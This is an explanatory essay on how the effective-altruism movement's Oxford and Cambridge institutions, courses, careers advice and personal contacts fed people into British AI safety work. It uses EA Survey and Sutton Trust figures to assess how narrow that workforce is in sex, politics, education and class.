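# Oxford, Cambridge and the social narrowness of the effective-altruist route into British AI safety

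## What was the Oxbridge route into AI safety?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and to act on the answer. AI safety is research and policy work whose purpose is to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. From about 2010 the movement supplied many of the people who went into AI safety in Britain. It had its first institutions in Oxford and strong student groups in both Oxford and Cambridge. The Oxbridge route is entry into the field through those groups and institutes, the career advice attached to them, and the personal contacts that came with both. ("Oxbridge" is the ordinary British contraction for the two universities taken together.)

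### How a movement about poverty came to AI

Effective altruism focused first on poverty. In 2009 two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. The argument was that money can save more lives in poor countries. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website, insecticide-treated bed nets can save a child's life in a poor country for about $5,500, while governments in rich countries typically spend more than $1 million to save a life. Anyone who thinks the two lives matter equally therefore has a reason to send the money abroad.

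The name came two years later. MacAskill wanted a word for people who lived this way, because the existing one was "do-gooder" and, he told colleagues, "it sucks". According to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way*, an essay mostly hostile to what the movement did next, they chose the Centre for Effective Altruism over the Alliance for Rational Compassion after two months of polling.

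The movement then turned in large part to AI. Effective altruists rank problems by scale, by how tractable they are, and by how few people already work on them. AI did well on scale because a system much more capable than its makers might escape their control, and the loss would fall on every later generation as well as on the living. Many in the movement also hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, a view called longtermism, which raises the stakes further. AI did well on neglect too. *Effective altruism in depth* puts the number of researchers working to keep AI systems true to human values at a few thousand, compared with hundreds of thousands or even millions making AI more powerful. The argument that the problem was tractable was weaker.

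Expected value connects these points. It multiplies the size of a benefit by the probability of getting it. Suppose some research programme lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. That is worth 8,000 lives if we count only the eight billion or so people now alive, and enormously more if we count everybody who might live later. The conclusion holds even if the one-in-a-million estimate is ten times too high.

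Nobody can check the one-in-a-million figure. A bed-net charity can count nets and deaths, but the Quillette essay objects that there are "scant metrics" for work on extinction, so the people who fund it can go on believing in it indefinitely. Funders knew this and accepted it. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of EA and AI safety groups, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. He wrote in 2016 that it was open to backing projects more than 90% likely to fail if their expected value was high enough.

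### The institutions and their dates

The oldest institution on this route, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, predates the effective-altruism movement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and its staff worked on existential risk (threats to human survival), AI alignment and AI governance. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide audience. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Its closing statement attributes this to "administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, which froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts.

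Giving What We Can began in 2009, as noted above. MacAskill dates the start of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity named after the rough number of hours in a working life, to October 2011. According to its *Our history*, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports EA groups and conferences, began the same year as an umbrella for the other two. Ord, whom the *CEA press kit* lists with MacAskill as a founder, was also on the research staff of Bostrom's institute, which shared an office with CEA for a time.

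Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had different founders: the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The University of Cambridge's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future* announced their proposal on 25 November 2012. The reading course that became BlueDot Impact started among Cambridge students and recent graduates in 2021, and its organisers made it a company in August 2022. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, it moved to London in 2023, made San Francisco its headquarters in 2026 and has trained more than 10,000 people.

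### One student's path

In about 2021, a friend might have persuaded a second-year mathematics student at Cambridge to join a discussion course run by the university's effective altruism group. Each week she would have read a few articles on charity, animals, future generations and AI, and discussed them with a handful of others and a slightly older student who led the group. The Centre for Effective Altruism supported such courses. By its own account, they reached hundreds of students in 2020, and it was paying for full-time organisers in 20 places.

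She is most interested in AI, so she takes a second course on that alone. EA Cambridge ran one on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, designed the curriculum. His *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* reported a cohort of about 150 participants and 25 facilitators from around the world. Groups of about five met for an hour and a half each week for seven weeks, with two hours of reading for each meeting. Participants could then spend four weeks on a project of their own.

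Her next step is a careers call with 80,000 Hours, which offers one-to-one advice. Its advisers favoured some causes over others. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) dates its ranking of AI as the most pressing problem to 2016. 80,000 Hours also runs a job board and does some headhunting. Her adviser suggests a few names and a conference.

The conference is EA Global, which CEA has run since 2015, or one of the smaller EAGx events that local organisers have put on since 2016. There are talks, but much of the value for a student is in meeting people who already do the work. CEA counts the connections people make at its events as a measure of success.

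Next she needs funding. A grant might support her for a few months while she finishes a piece of research, or a summer fellowship might give her a desk and a mentor. After that she applies for jobs at university institutes, charities, AI companies or government teams such as the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI, the British government's AI testing body, grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. BlueDot Impact says people who took its courses now work at AISI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among other places.

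Real careers were messier than this. Bernardi (2023), in *Jamie Bernardi*, a short memoir for the magazine of St John's College, Cambridge, recounts that he arrived at university in 2015 to study physical sciences and made friends who liked to discuss neglected problems, including AI. He graduated in 2019 and spent two years as a machine learning engineer at a Cambridge start-up, training software to recognise the sounds of breaking glass and barking dogs. During the pandemic he worked part-time with researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute on a pessimistic algorithm that asks a human for help when its next action might do harm. A grant let him leave his job and continue full-time.

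Bernardi had meant to go on to a doctorate. While still in Cambridge, he met his two future co-founders, one of them from his own college. He also took over the AI safety course, because it had taken him "four long years" to reach the front of the field and he thought others could do it faster. By the autumn of 2023, BlueDot was teaching the policymakers responsible for writing Britain's AI regulation. Bernardi's route into the field depended on friends, a local institute, a grant and a chance meeting, all within reach of one Cambridge college except for the institute's Oxford staff. He doesn't mention a careers call or a conference.

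The Oxbridge route was one of several. Some people came to AI safety from doctorates in machine learning or from other work inside AI companies. Others came through the American rationalist community around the website LessWrong and its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, or read *Superintelligence* and started writing to researchers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell already had a long career in AI when he helped to found the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Price, Rees and Tallinn were also established figures when they proposed their centre, and no student group had recruited them. The routes also overlapped, since most participants in Cambridge's 2021 online course lived outside Britain.

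The route no longer exists in its old form. The Future of Humanity Institute has closed, and BlueDot has its headquarters in California. 80,000 Hours, which says it became independent of its parent charity on 1 April 2025, now focuses on AGI and does less to build the wider EA community.

### Three kinds of narrowness

People who call this workforce narrow may mean any of three things. Social narrowness is similarity in class, sex or ethnicity. One participant in the 2021 course, for example, remarked that the guest speakers made it clear how few women worked in AI safety. Educational narrowness is similarity in university or subject, as when two of a company's three founders went to the same college. Ideological narrowness is similarity in moral and political views. Karnofsky worried about this in his own organisation. He wrote that close relationships among effective altruists working on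 the same cause greatly raised the risk that funders would not weigh the evidence objectively, but that "echo chambers" were a risk worth running for the sake of an occasional very large success.

The first two are easy to confuse in Britain, because the school and university someone attended are good indicators of their class. About 7% of the population went to a private, fee-charging school, but *Elitist Britain 2025* (Holt-White, Latham and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the social mobility charity the Sutton Trust, found that 36% of people in the country's most influential jobs had. Under 1% of the population went to Oxford or Cambridge, compared with 21% of people in those jobs.

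Private schooling is a rough indicator of a well-off childhood. Holt-White and colleagues report that 74% of private pupils in Year 11 (aged 15 to 16) come from the top quarter of households by income, and 13% from the bottom half. Full means-tested bursaries account for 1% of places. The Sutton Trust would prefer employers to ask each staff member instead what their parents did for a living when that staff member was 14.

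An Oxbridge degree is a weaker sign of class than private schooling. Its holders passed a very selective admissions process at about 18, and they usually gain useful friends and a name that employers recognise. Plenty of them come from state schools. Among permanent secretaries, the civil servants who head government departments, 66% went to Oxbridge and 47% to a private school, so at least 19% must have reached Oxbridge without private schooling. Think tanks are a closer comparison for AI policy work. Holt-White and colleagues found that 37% of senior think tank staff went to Oxbridge, the eighth-highest share among the 46 professions they ranked. But only 25% went to a private school, below the average for top jobs.

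So a profession can draw heavily on two universities and still be less socially exclusive than comparable professions. A profession can also be socially exclusive without recruiting mainly from those universities. Among leading actors, 32% went to a private school, more than four times the share in the population, but most of the graduates among them studied at British universities outside the Russell Group, a set of large research universities that includes Oxford and Cambridge.

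Neither a person's university nor their family's income determines their opinions. Over 40% of newspaper columnists are Oxbridge graduates, and they regularly disagree with one another. Conversely, an online course can bring together people from a dozen countries and a dozen universities who have all read the same two books and been persuaded by them. A count of Oxbridge degrees among AI safety staff would therefore be weak evidence of their parents' incomes, and weaker evidence of whether they are longtermists.

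### The charge and the defence

Critics, notably the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, say that this route gave a field of public importance to a small group of people with similar backgrounds, education and outlooks. They add that such people are likely to share blind spots about which harms matter, and that their financial backing and contacts helped their opinions reach government ahead of other people's.

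The organisers reply that they had little money and few staff in the early years, and that a handful of universities, which CEA came to call focus universities, had unusually many able students willing to change careers to work on a neglected problem. They say that spreading the same effort evenly across the country would have produced fewer researchers at a time when hardly anyone else was training them.

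## How socially narrow were the people who took it?

They were mostly male, mostly left of centre and far more likely than other people to have gone to a famous university. It is much less clear how well-off their parents were, because hardly anyone has asked. Nearly all the figures describe members of the effective altruism movement worldwide, not the British AI safety workforce, and nobody appears to have published a breakdown of that workforce by class, school or university.

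### Who answers the EA Survey

Most of what we know comes from the EA Survey, which researchers have run among effective altruists every year or two since 2014. Rethink Charity reported the 2019 round, which had 2,513 valid responses and the most useful question about universities. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* covered 2,166 people and included two questions about family background. The 2024 round had 2,078 respondents.

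None of these surveys uses a random sample. The researchers reach people through the movement's newsletter, social media and similar channels, and people choose whether to answer. There is no list of all effective altruists, so nobody can say how far the respondents differ from the rest. The researchers suspect that they miss less committed members, but this may matter little here, since people who changed career to work on AI were presumably among the more committed.

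In 2024, 68.8% of respondents were men, 26.3% were women, and the other 5% were non-binary or described their gender in their own words. The share of men fell from 75.9% in 2014, mostly by 2018, and has stayed between 66% and 71% since then.

Personnel Today's *Alan Turing Institute employees question commitment to diversity* reports that the workforce of Britain's national institute for data science and AI was 53% male. The institute's leadership was 68% male (13 men and six women), which was among the complaints staff made in an open letter. The effective altruism movement as a whole had about the same sex ratio as the institute's leadership.

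In 2024, 75% of respondents were White, 10.3% were Asian and 4.9% gave two or more ethnic identities. The White share had hardly changed since 2020, when 75.9% ticked only White. Rethink Charity's 2019 figure of 86.9% is not directly comparable, because respondents could tick several boxes and it counts everyone who ticked White, including those who also ticked something else. Counted the same way, the 2020 figure was about 83%. There is also no obvious population to compare the respondents with, because those in 2019 lived in 60 countries and the headline results do not separate out British residents.

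### Politics and moral views

Ideological narrowness is more pronounced. In 2024, 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 11.9% in the centre and 4.5% on the right or centre-right, while 7.3% called themselves libertarian. The 2019 figures were similar, with 72% on the left and just over 3% on the right. As Rethink Charity pointed out, these labels mean different things in different countries, and a single left-right scale hides much disagreement.

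Between 2022 and 2024 the share who chose "left" fell and the share who chose centre-left rose. One reader suggested that left-wingers had quit the movement after its scandals. The survey team checked this by tracking people who gave the same email address or account in both years. Of the 228 left-wing respondents from 2022 they could trace, 61 had moved to the centre-left. Left-wingers were about as likely to drop out of the data (77%) as people in the centre (74%).

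People on the centre-right and right disappeared more often, at 85% and 83%, but the comparison included only 79 of them, too few to support much of a conclusion. Those who disappeared also may not have left the movement, because the 2024 round drew about 40% fewer people than the 2022 one.

Moral views were more uniform than politics. Rethink Charity found that 80.7% of respondents in 2019 identified with consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results, and most of them were utilitarians. Left-leaning young graduates are common in most rich countries, but a group in which four in five share one contested moral theory is unusual. About 86% of respondents were atheist, agnostic or non-religious, and 46% were vegetarian or vegan.

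Part of that comes from how the researchers defined the sample. For 2019 they kept only people who said they subscribed to the movement's basic ideas and accepted the label, however loosely, which cut 2,987 responses to 2,513. A movement concerned with how to do the most good will attract people who already judge actions by results, so the figure cannot show that the movement changed anyone's mind.

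### Oxford, Cambridge and two different questions

In 2024, 1,652 respondents named at least one university they had attended. Oxford came first at 4.7%, then Cambridge at 3.5% and Harvard at 2.4%. About 30% had been to a university in the world's top 25, and nearly 80% to one in the top 200. The survey team put some of this down to heavier recruiting at those universities, and some to their being in English-speaking countries.

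Rethink Charity received 1,556 valid answers to its university question in 2019. Of these, 7.7% were for Oxford or Cambridge and 6.8% for the Ivy League, a group of eight old and selective American universities.

The 2024 figures for Oxford and Cambridge add up to 8.2%, but this does not show that the Oxbridge share had risen from 7.7% in 2019. Rethink Charity asked where people had taken their first degree (an associate's or bachelor's), while the 2024 team asked for any university attended and let respondents name up to five. Somebody who studied at Leeds and then went to Oxford for a doctorate is therefore missing from the 2019 figure but present in the 2024 one. Adding Oxford to Cambridge also counts twice anybody who went to both.

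It is also unclear whether Oxford's 4.7% is a share of respondents or of all the universities they named. Respondents named 1.57 universities each on average, so if it is a share of universities named, about 7.4% of respondents had attended Oxford and about 5.5% had attended Cambridge.

The 2020 round is more comparable with 2024, because Rethink Priorities also asked about any university attended. It found that 8.7% had been to Oxford or Cambridge at some point, only one point higher than the first-degree figure from the year before. This suggests that postgraduates who arrived from elsewhere account for little of the Oxbridge presence. Rethink Charity found that 20% had taken a first degree at one of the world's top 20 universities. The 30% from 2024 is not evidence of a rise, because it covers more universities and more kinds of study.

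### How Oxbridge were the British respondents?

The survey is international, which may partly explain why the figure is only 7.7% for a movement that started in Oxford. In 2019, only 16% of respondents lived in Britain, compared with 39% in the United States. A rough calculation gives an upper limit on the figure for respondents living in Britain.

At most about 48% of respondents living in Britain had a first degree from Oxford or Cambridge. Oxbridge graduates made up 7.7% of the whole sample and British residents 16%, so the share would reach 48% only if every Oxbridge graduate in the sample lived in Britain. That would be about 120 graduates among roughly 250 British residents.

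One of the calculation's two assumptions, that no Oxbridge graduate had moved abroad, is certainly false, and correcting it lowers the figure. The share would be 36% if a quarter of these graduates lived abroad and 24% if half did.

The other assumption is that British residents made up 16% of the people who answered the university question, as they did of the whole sample. Only 62% of respondents gave a valid answer, so the true share could easily be a few points higher or lower. If it were 12%, the upper limit would rise from 48% to 64%. The limit is therefore uncertain, but something between a quarter and a half seems a fair estimate.

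Educational narrowness also includes what people studied. Of the 1,916 people who answered Rethink Charity's question on this, more than half had taken science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Computer science and mathematics were the most common subjects, economics came third, and philosophy, the founders' own subject, came fifth.

### What the surveys say about class

In 2020 Rethink Priorities asked respondents whether financial or employment instability had been a major worry for them or their families when they were children. Only a small minority said it often or always had been. Rethink Priorities warned against relying on this result, though it would fit a movement of people from comfortable homes. The question is not a standard one, so there is no comparable figure for the wider population. The answers also combine how poor a family was, how poor it felt, and how prone to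 worry the respondent is.

In the same survey, 17.2% of respondents said they were in the first generation of their family to go to university. The figure was 20.5% among those living in Britain and 11.5% among those in the United States. Rethink Priorities gave a rough comparison for the United States, where 33% of students in 2011–12 had parents who had not been to college, but none for Britain.

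The British figure is hard to interpret on its own. If Britain's share of the sample was about the same as in 2019, the figure rests on about 350 people, with a margin of error of about four points either way. It also depends on respondents' ages, because having parents without degrees was quite ordinary two generations ago, when far fewer people went to university. And it measures parents' education better than their money, since the daughter of a plumber who owns his own firm may be a first-generation student, while a badly paid curate's daughter probably isn't.

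The strongest statement on class came from a member of the survey team, replying to a reader of the 2024 results who had asked for questions about income. They said that the movement seemed to be of "strikingly high" socio-economic background and that the subject was relatively neglected. They added that the team would recommend a different measure from the one it had been asked to use in 2020. This is the opinion of someone who knows the data well, but they gave no figure to support it.

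Income would not settle the question anyway, because a 23-year-old living on a small research grant may have two surgeons for parents. Earlier rounds of the survey found surprisingly low incomes, which the team thought was probably because so many respondents were students or had only just started work.

It would be much better to ask people about their parents' jobs, as the Sutton Trust recommends, and what type of school they attended. There are no reported answers to either question from any of the three rounds, so the remaining evidence is indirect and comes from university attendance. According to Holt-White and colleagues, 66.2% of Oxford's British undergraduates in 2024 and 71% of Cambridge's came from state schools, compared with 88% of all A-level students (those taking the main school-leaving exams).

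If the movement's Oxbridge members were typical of their universities, about three in ten of them would have come from outside the state sector. That is about two and a half times the rate among A-level students, but most members would still have come from state schools. Holt-White and colleagues point out that some of those state schools are themselves socially selective, so school type understates the advantage. But no figures support the claim that the British membership came mainly from private schools.

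### Compared with other British elites

*Elitist Britain 2019*, by the Sutton Trust and Social Mobility Commission, is the natural comparison for the 2019 survey. Its researchers looked up the schools and universities of more than 5,000 people in high-ranking jobs and found that 24% had been to Oxford or Cambridge and 39% to a private school. The 2025 edition, by Holt-White and colleagues, counted only the universities where people had completed an undergraduate degree, which is close to Rethink Charity's question. The table compares the 2025 figures and the overall 2019 figures with the calculated limit for British respondents to the EA Survey.

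| Group | Oxford or Cambridge | Private school |
|---|---|---|
| All top jobs, 2019 | 24% | 39% |
| All top jobs, 2025 | 21% | 36% |
| Senior think tank staff, 2025 | 37% | 25% |
| Special political advisers, 2025 | 33% | 20% |
| Charity chief executives, 2025 | 18% | 34% |
| Technology company chief executives, 2025 | 17% | 26% |
| British residents in the EA Survey, 2019 | 48% at most | not known |
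| General population | under 1% | 7% |

If half of the Oxbridge graduates in the EA Survey had moved abroad, 24% of the British respondents would be Oxbridge graduates, the same share as in the 2019 elite, which included judges, ministers and company chairs. If fewer had moved, the share would be higher. Either result is remarkable for a group with a median age of 28, many of them students.

Think tanks and political advisers are a closer match than business or the big charities, because they work on policy. Like think-tank staff, many advisers have Oxbridge degrees but relatively few went to private school. The movement's British members may well have had similar schooling, but that is a guess.

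The Sutton Trust's side of the comparison has weaknesses too. Its researchers gathered most of their data from sources such as LinkedIn, *Who's Who* and newspapers, and could not trace everybody. They found schools for only 62 of 104 charity chief executives, so the 34% in the table is about 21 people. Leaders are also older than the movement's members, and went to university when Oxford and Cambridge took far fewer state pupils than they do now. Among people in top jobs who had been to Oxbridge, private schooling was more than twice as common as a comprehensive education, but that ratio would be a poor estimate for people who graduated in 2015.

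Many EA organisations are charities. Personnel Today reported on *Social Mobility in the Charity Sector*, a review by Duncan Exley, a former director of the Equality Trust, for the EY Foundation. Exley concluded that charities were less likely than public or private employers to hire working-class people. Nine in ten charities recruited most of their trustees by word of mouth, though two-thirds said they were looking for more diverse boards. One study in the review found that only one of 100 charities tracked the class background of its staff.

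The lack of class data on effective altruism is normal for the charity sector. Without such data, neither critics nor EA charities can show whether these charities do better or worse on class than others.

### What is known about British AI safety workers

The AI Security Institute, the largest government employer in the field, appears to publish no figures on where its staff first went to university or what their parents did for a living. It describes them by where they used to work. It has more than 100 technical staff from industry, universities and non-profit laboratories. Its interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, its chief technology officer came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

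A figure for the whole of AISI's parent department would not show the class backgrounds of AISI's researchers, because it would also cover a much larger number of ordinary civil servants. The civil service does collect data on class. Holt-White and colleagues cite research by the Social Mobility Commission, which found that 18% of senior civil servants came from disadvantaged backgrounds and one in four had been to private school. But many of AISI's technical staff came from outside government, so these figures are a poor guide to their backgrounds.

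Not everyone at the top of British AI safety came from a privileged home. Nate Burnikell joined the civil service through a government summer internship for undergraduates from lower socio-economic backgrounds, according to his profile on the government's website (*Nate Burnikell*). He was later head of safety at the taskforce that became AISI, and then deputy director of AISI's research unit. His is only one career, so it doesn't show what background was typical.

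People inside the field think it is narrow. Explaining why it cares about recruiting widely, SAINTS, a doctoral training centre for safe AI at the University of York, says that AI safety "suffers from poor representation across many characteristics, particularly ethnicity and gender". This is an insider's judgement, not based on a count, and the centre does not name class among the main problems.

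The closest thing to a survey of the workforce covers technical researchers. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes about 125 people who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. AE Studio, the company that ran the survey, asked about demographics and personality as well as opinions. It also ran a parallel survey of effective altruists to compare the two groups, which overlap but are not the same.

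The project was about the research community as a whole, though, and 125 people is a small sample. If 16% of them lived in Britain, as in the 2019 EA Survey, there would be about 20 British residents, and one person would shift any percentage for that group by five points.

That leaves the EA Survey, which is only a rough stand-in for the workforce because most respondents do not work in AI safety. In 2024 only 28.7% said their main approach to doing good was full-time work on an important problem, and AI is one of several such problems. Another 26.5% mainly gave money.

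Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises an analysis of how cause priorities related to demographics among about 1,850 respondents to the 2024 survey. People who rank AI first do not necessarily work in it, and many AI safety researchers came through doctorates or technology companies and may never have answered an EA questionnaire.

In the 2024 data, research was the main career strategy of 20.2% of men and 14% of women. Applied to the numbers of men and women in the sample, those rates imply that men were about 79% of the two groups' would-be researchers, compared with 72% of the two groups overall. If the people who went into technical AI safety resembled the movement's researchers, they were more male than the movement, and its figures would understate the share of men among them.

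Women, however, were more likely than men to be aiming for jobs in running organisations, community building or communications. They also seemed more likely to choose government and policy, although that gap was too small to rule out chance. The gender balance of an AI safety charity's operations team could therefore be quite different from that of its research team, and a single figure for the movement would fit neither well.

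## How did recruitment through student groups and friends narrow the field?

A student taking the Oxbridge route into AI safety had to get into Oxford or Cambridge, hear about effective altruism there, find time for its courses, live on short grants for a while and then get hired. People dropped out at each stage, some kinds of people more than others. Nobody appears to have followed a year group through all these stages. The evidence is good for university admissions but thin for almost everything after that.

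### How small advantages multiply

Some invented numbers illustrate the effect. Suppose Britain has 100,000 students able enough to work in AI safety, and 5% of them (5,000) are at Oxford or Cambridge. The student groups there are large and active, so 40% of those students (2,000) meet the idea in person. Elsewhere only 2% do, which is 1,900 of the other 95,000. Oxford and Cambridge students then make up 2,000 of the 3,900 who have met the idea, or 51%. If they are also twice as likely as the other 1,900 to get a job in the field, they take 68% of the jobs.

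The reason is easier to see in terms of odds. Oxbridge students start at 1 to 19 against everybody else. They are twenty times as likely to meet the idea, which makes the odds 20 to 19, and twice as likely to get the job, which makes them 40 to 19. That last doubling could come from three advantages of 25% each (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 is 1.95), each of which hardly anyone would notice, such as a few more free evenings, a bit more family money and a few more friends in the field.

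Recruitment through student groups and friends can narrow the field without anyone intending to exclude people. An organiser can welcome everyone who turns up, and an employer can honestly pick the best of the people she has met.

The result depends heavily on how much more likely Oxbridge students were to meet the idea than students elsewhere, which nobody has measured. If 20% of Oxbridge students had met it instead of 40%, Oxbridge would supply 34% of those who had, which is within the range of a quarter to a half estimated above for British respondents to the EA Survey. If the Oxbridge figure stayed at 40% but groups elsewhere reached 8% of students instead of 2%, the Oxbridge share would fall from 51% to 21%. There was certainly some difference, because CEA concentrated its support on its focus universities.

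### Who gets into Oxford and Cambridge

Private schools teach about 6.4% of pupils. According to Times Higher Education's *Oxbridge state school intake creeps up after years of declines* (2026), they supplied about a third of Oxford's British entrants in 2025. State schools supplied 66.5%, slightly more than the year before but less than the 68.2% in 2021. Cambridge's state-school share also rose slightly, to 72.5%. About a fifth of entrants at each university came from areas classed as deprived, slightly less than in 2021, and 6.6% of Oxford's had once qualified for free school meals.

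The skew is clearer by neighbourhood than by school type. The University of Cambridge's *Undergraduate Admissions Statistics* (2025) reports that 54% of the home students accepted in the 2024 admissions round came from the fifth of neighbourhoods where young people are most likely to go to university. Under 6% came from the fifth where they are least likely to. Most of that gap already existed among home applicants, 47% of whom came from the first group of neighbourhoods.

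Many very able people study elsewhere. In the same round, 5,617 unsuccessful applicants to Cambridge went on to get at least A*AA at A-level, the standard that nearly all its entrants meet. That is about twice the 2,781 home students it accepted. A recruiter who visited only Cambridge would have missed them.

Technical AI safety draws on particular subjects, and the share of students from state schools varies between them. At Cambridge, 80% of the home students accepted for computer science came from state schools, compared with 71% across the university. The figure for philosophy was 62.5%, but with only 40 students, one person changes it by 2.5 percentage points.

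In mathematics at Cambridge, state-school pupils received 79% of the offers but took 71% of the places. Based on those percentages, about 40% of state pupils with an offer took a place, compared with about 63% of private pupils. The rest missed the conditions of their offer or went somewhere else. So in one of the subjects that matter most to AI safety, much of the narrowing happened after Cambridge had made its offers.

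### Spare evenings

The Cambridge course on AGI safety took about three and a half hours a week, which is a modest commitment for a student whose parents pay the rent but harder for one who has to fit it around bar shifts.

The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, found in its *Student Academic Experience Survey 2026* (2026) that 65% of full-time undergraduates had paid work in term, and that those who worked averaged nearly 14 hours a week. *Student Academic Experience Survey 2025* (Neves, Freeman and colleagues, 2025) put the share at 68% in 2025, 56% in 2024 and 42% in 2020. If jobs kept people away from discussion courses, they probably kept fewer away when the Oxbridge route was busiest than they would now.

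According to The Press and Journal's *University students spending more hours doing paid work while studying* (2024), the institute's director responded to the 2024 round by warning of a division between students who can afford a "traditional" university experience and those who have to earn. An evening discussion group with free reading is part of that traditional experience. Oxford also advises its undergraduates against relying on term-time earnings, so its students may have had more free evenings than students elsewhere, although they also have a heavy load of essays and problem sheets.

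This evidence makes the filter plausible but doesn't establish it. The surveys cover students in general, and there seem to be no figures on whether people with jobs signed up less often or dropped out sooner. A keen student with a job could manage three and a half hours. The effect may be larger later on, for students who want to help run the group or spend a vacation on research, because those activities take much more time and are how people get noticed.

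### Short grants and insecure first jobs

*On elitism in EA*, a post on the movement's online forum, says that one benefit of selecting people from elite universities is that they tend to have a baseline of financial stability. They need it because careers in the movement are less stable than alternatives such as teaching or medicine. Someone worried about class could cite the same passage as evidence against elite selection.

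In an invented example, two equally good graduates each win a six-month grant, with an even chance of a second. If the second grant doesn't come, each will need three months to find a job, and living costs are £1,200 a month. One can move back in with her parents in London, so the gap costs her very little. The other would need £3,600 that she doesn't have, so it would be sensible for her to turn the grant down and join a bank.

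Grants also let people into the field. Bernardi could leave his engineering job because he had a grant, and without grants only people with savings could have done the same. Short grants were better for poorer entrants than unpaid work but worse than a permanent post, so whether they narrowed the field depends on which of the two they are compared with. There appears to be no study of the family backgrounds of people who accepted or refused such grants.

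Pay and unpaid work also matter. *Increasing diversity and inclusion and solving structural problems in the EA community*, another forum post, argues that the movement hires people with a lot of privilege because multiple EA organisations offer low wages, draw on narrow pools of candidates and don't pay for trial tasks, and most people in the world cannot afford to work for free. The point about working for free is hard to dispute. The claim about employers is weaker, because "multiple" could mean a few or many, and other people in the movement say that its salaries are above average for charities. Even a decent salary would not solve the problem if the contract lasted only six months.

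Established academics also had something to lose by working on AI safety. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws partly on interviews with people in effective altruism and existential risk research in Oxford, Cambridge, London and the San Francisco Bay Area. A computer science professor said that if he spent more time on AI safety, "I would stop getting funding", and he would be able to support fewer students. Those who did choose the field thought its expected moral value outweighed what they gave up. Such sacrifices favour people with strong convictions as well as people with savings, so they would have made the field more alike in outlook even if they had not changed its class mix. Most of the interviews date from 2016 to 2021, before AI safety became fashionable.

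### Who feels at home

In *Where is the social justice in EA*, a forum poster wondered whether working-class people who had dropped out of high school might have good ideas about doing good, and how the movement would know. The poster acknowledged that the stereotype behind the question might be wrong. The question is fair for any group whose leaders mostly have graduate degrees, but an outsider's impression is weak evidence about who left and why.

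The discussion groups on the AGI safety course had about five members. If 26% of participants were women, as in the movement as a whole in 2024, and organisers filled the groups at random, about 30% of the women would be the only woman in their group. The same calculation gives 40% for students whose parents had not been to university, using the 20.5% that Rethink Priorities found among British residents. Students could be isolated in this way even if everyone was welcoming.

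Being the only one from a particular background probably puts some people off. If so, the effect compounds, because next year's members are largely friends of this year's. But there are no published drop-out figures by class for these courses. The closest is thin evidence from the EA Survey that right-leaning respondents were more likely to stop responding between rounds.

Effective altruism's style of argument probably narrowed the field at least as much as its social networks did. Ranking problems by expected value appeals to people who enjoy quantifying things, many of whom are already studying mathematics, economics or computer science.

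### Who already knows the person hiring

Alex Altair, an independent researcher, had vetted applicants for his new team, Dovetail. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, he says that everything is much easier with someone he already knows and can message. When a stranger from the internet applies, his reaction is "Well, now I have to vet you."

It is reasonable for him to feel this way about his own time, which is scarce. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that 40 people apply for one job and the employer knows five of them. Checking a friend takes an hour, checking a stranger takes five, and she has 20 hours, so she checks all five friends and three strangers. If she then chooses fairly among those eight, each friend has a one-in-eight chance of the job and each stranger who applied has about one in 93. The friends are nearly twelve times as likely to get it, so the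 factor of two in the earlier example is cautious.

A recruiter could spread her time differently or give every applicant the same short test. Some organisations did later change how they hired. Some organisations also wanted value-alignment, meaning agreement with the movement's aims, which a friend can vouch for far more easily than an applicant can show on a CV.

Publications normally help strangers get hired, because an employer can read them without knowing the person. AI safety made less use of them than most sciences. Transformer reports that David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues, and one common answer was that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The field's own venue, the AI Alignment Forum, was also hard to enter, because a researcher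 has to earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment for a living is not enough.

Altair's remark is direct evidence that knowing people matters, and he had no reason to invent it. But it is one person's account, and he was not describing a British employer. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes a field concentrated in London and the Bay Area, where researchers often live with, date and get money from one another. There is no published count of how many people in British AI safety jobs knew their employer beforehand, or how many of those relationships began at Oxford or Cambridge.

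### What the route added and what it inherited

Subject choice could account for the whole gender imbalance. Among the students Cambridge accepted in 2024, men were 80% in computer science, 77% in mathematics and 60% in philosophy, but 48% across the university. An equal mix of those three subjects would be 73% male. In the EA Survey for the same year, 69% of respondents were men. The comparison is loose, because the survey covers many countries and ages, but it suggests that an unfriendly atmosphere would explain little of the imbalance. The organisers had some choice about which students to approach, and a group that had recruited evenly across Cambridge would have been about half women.

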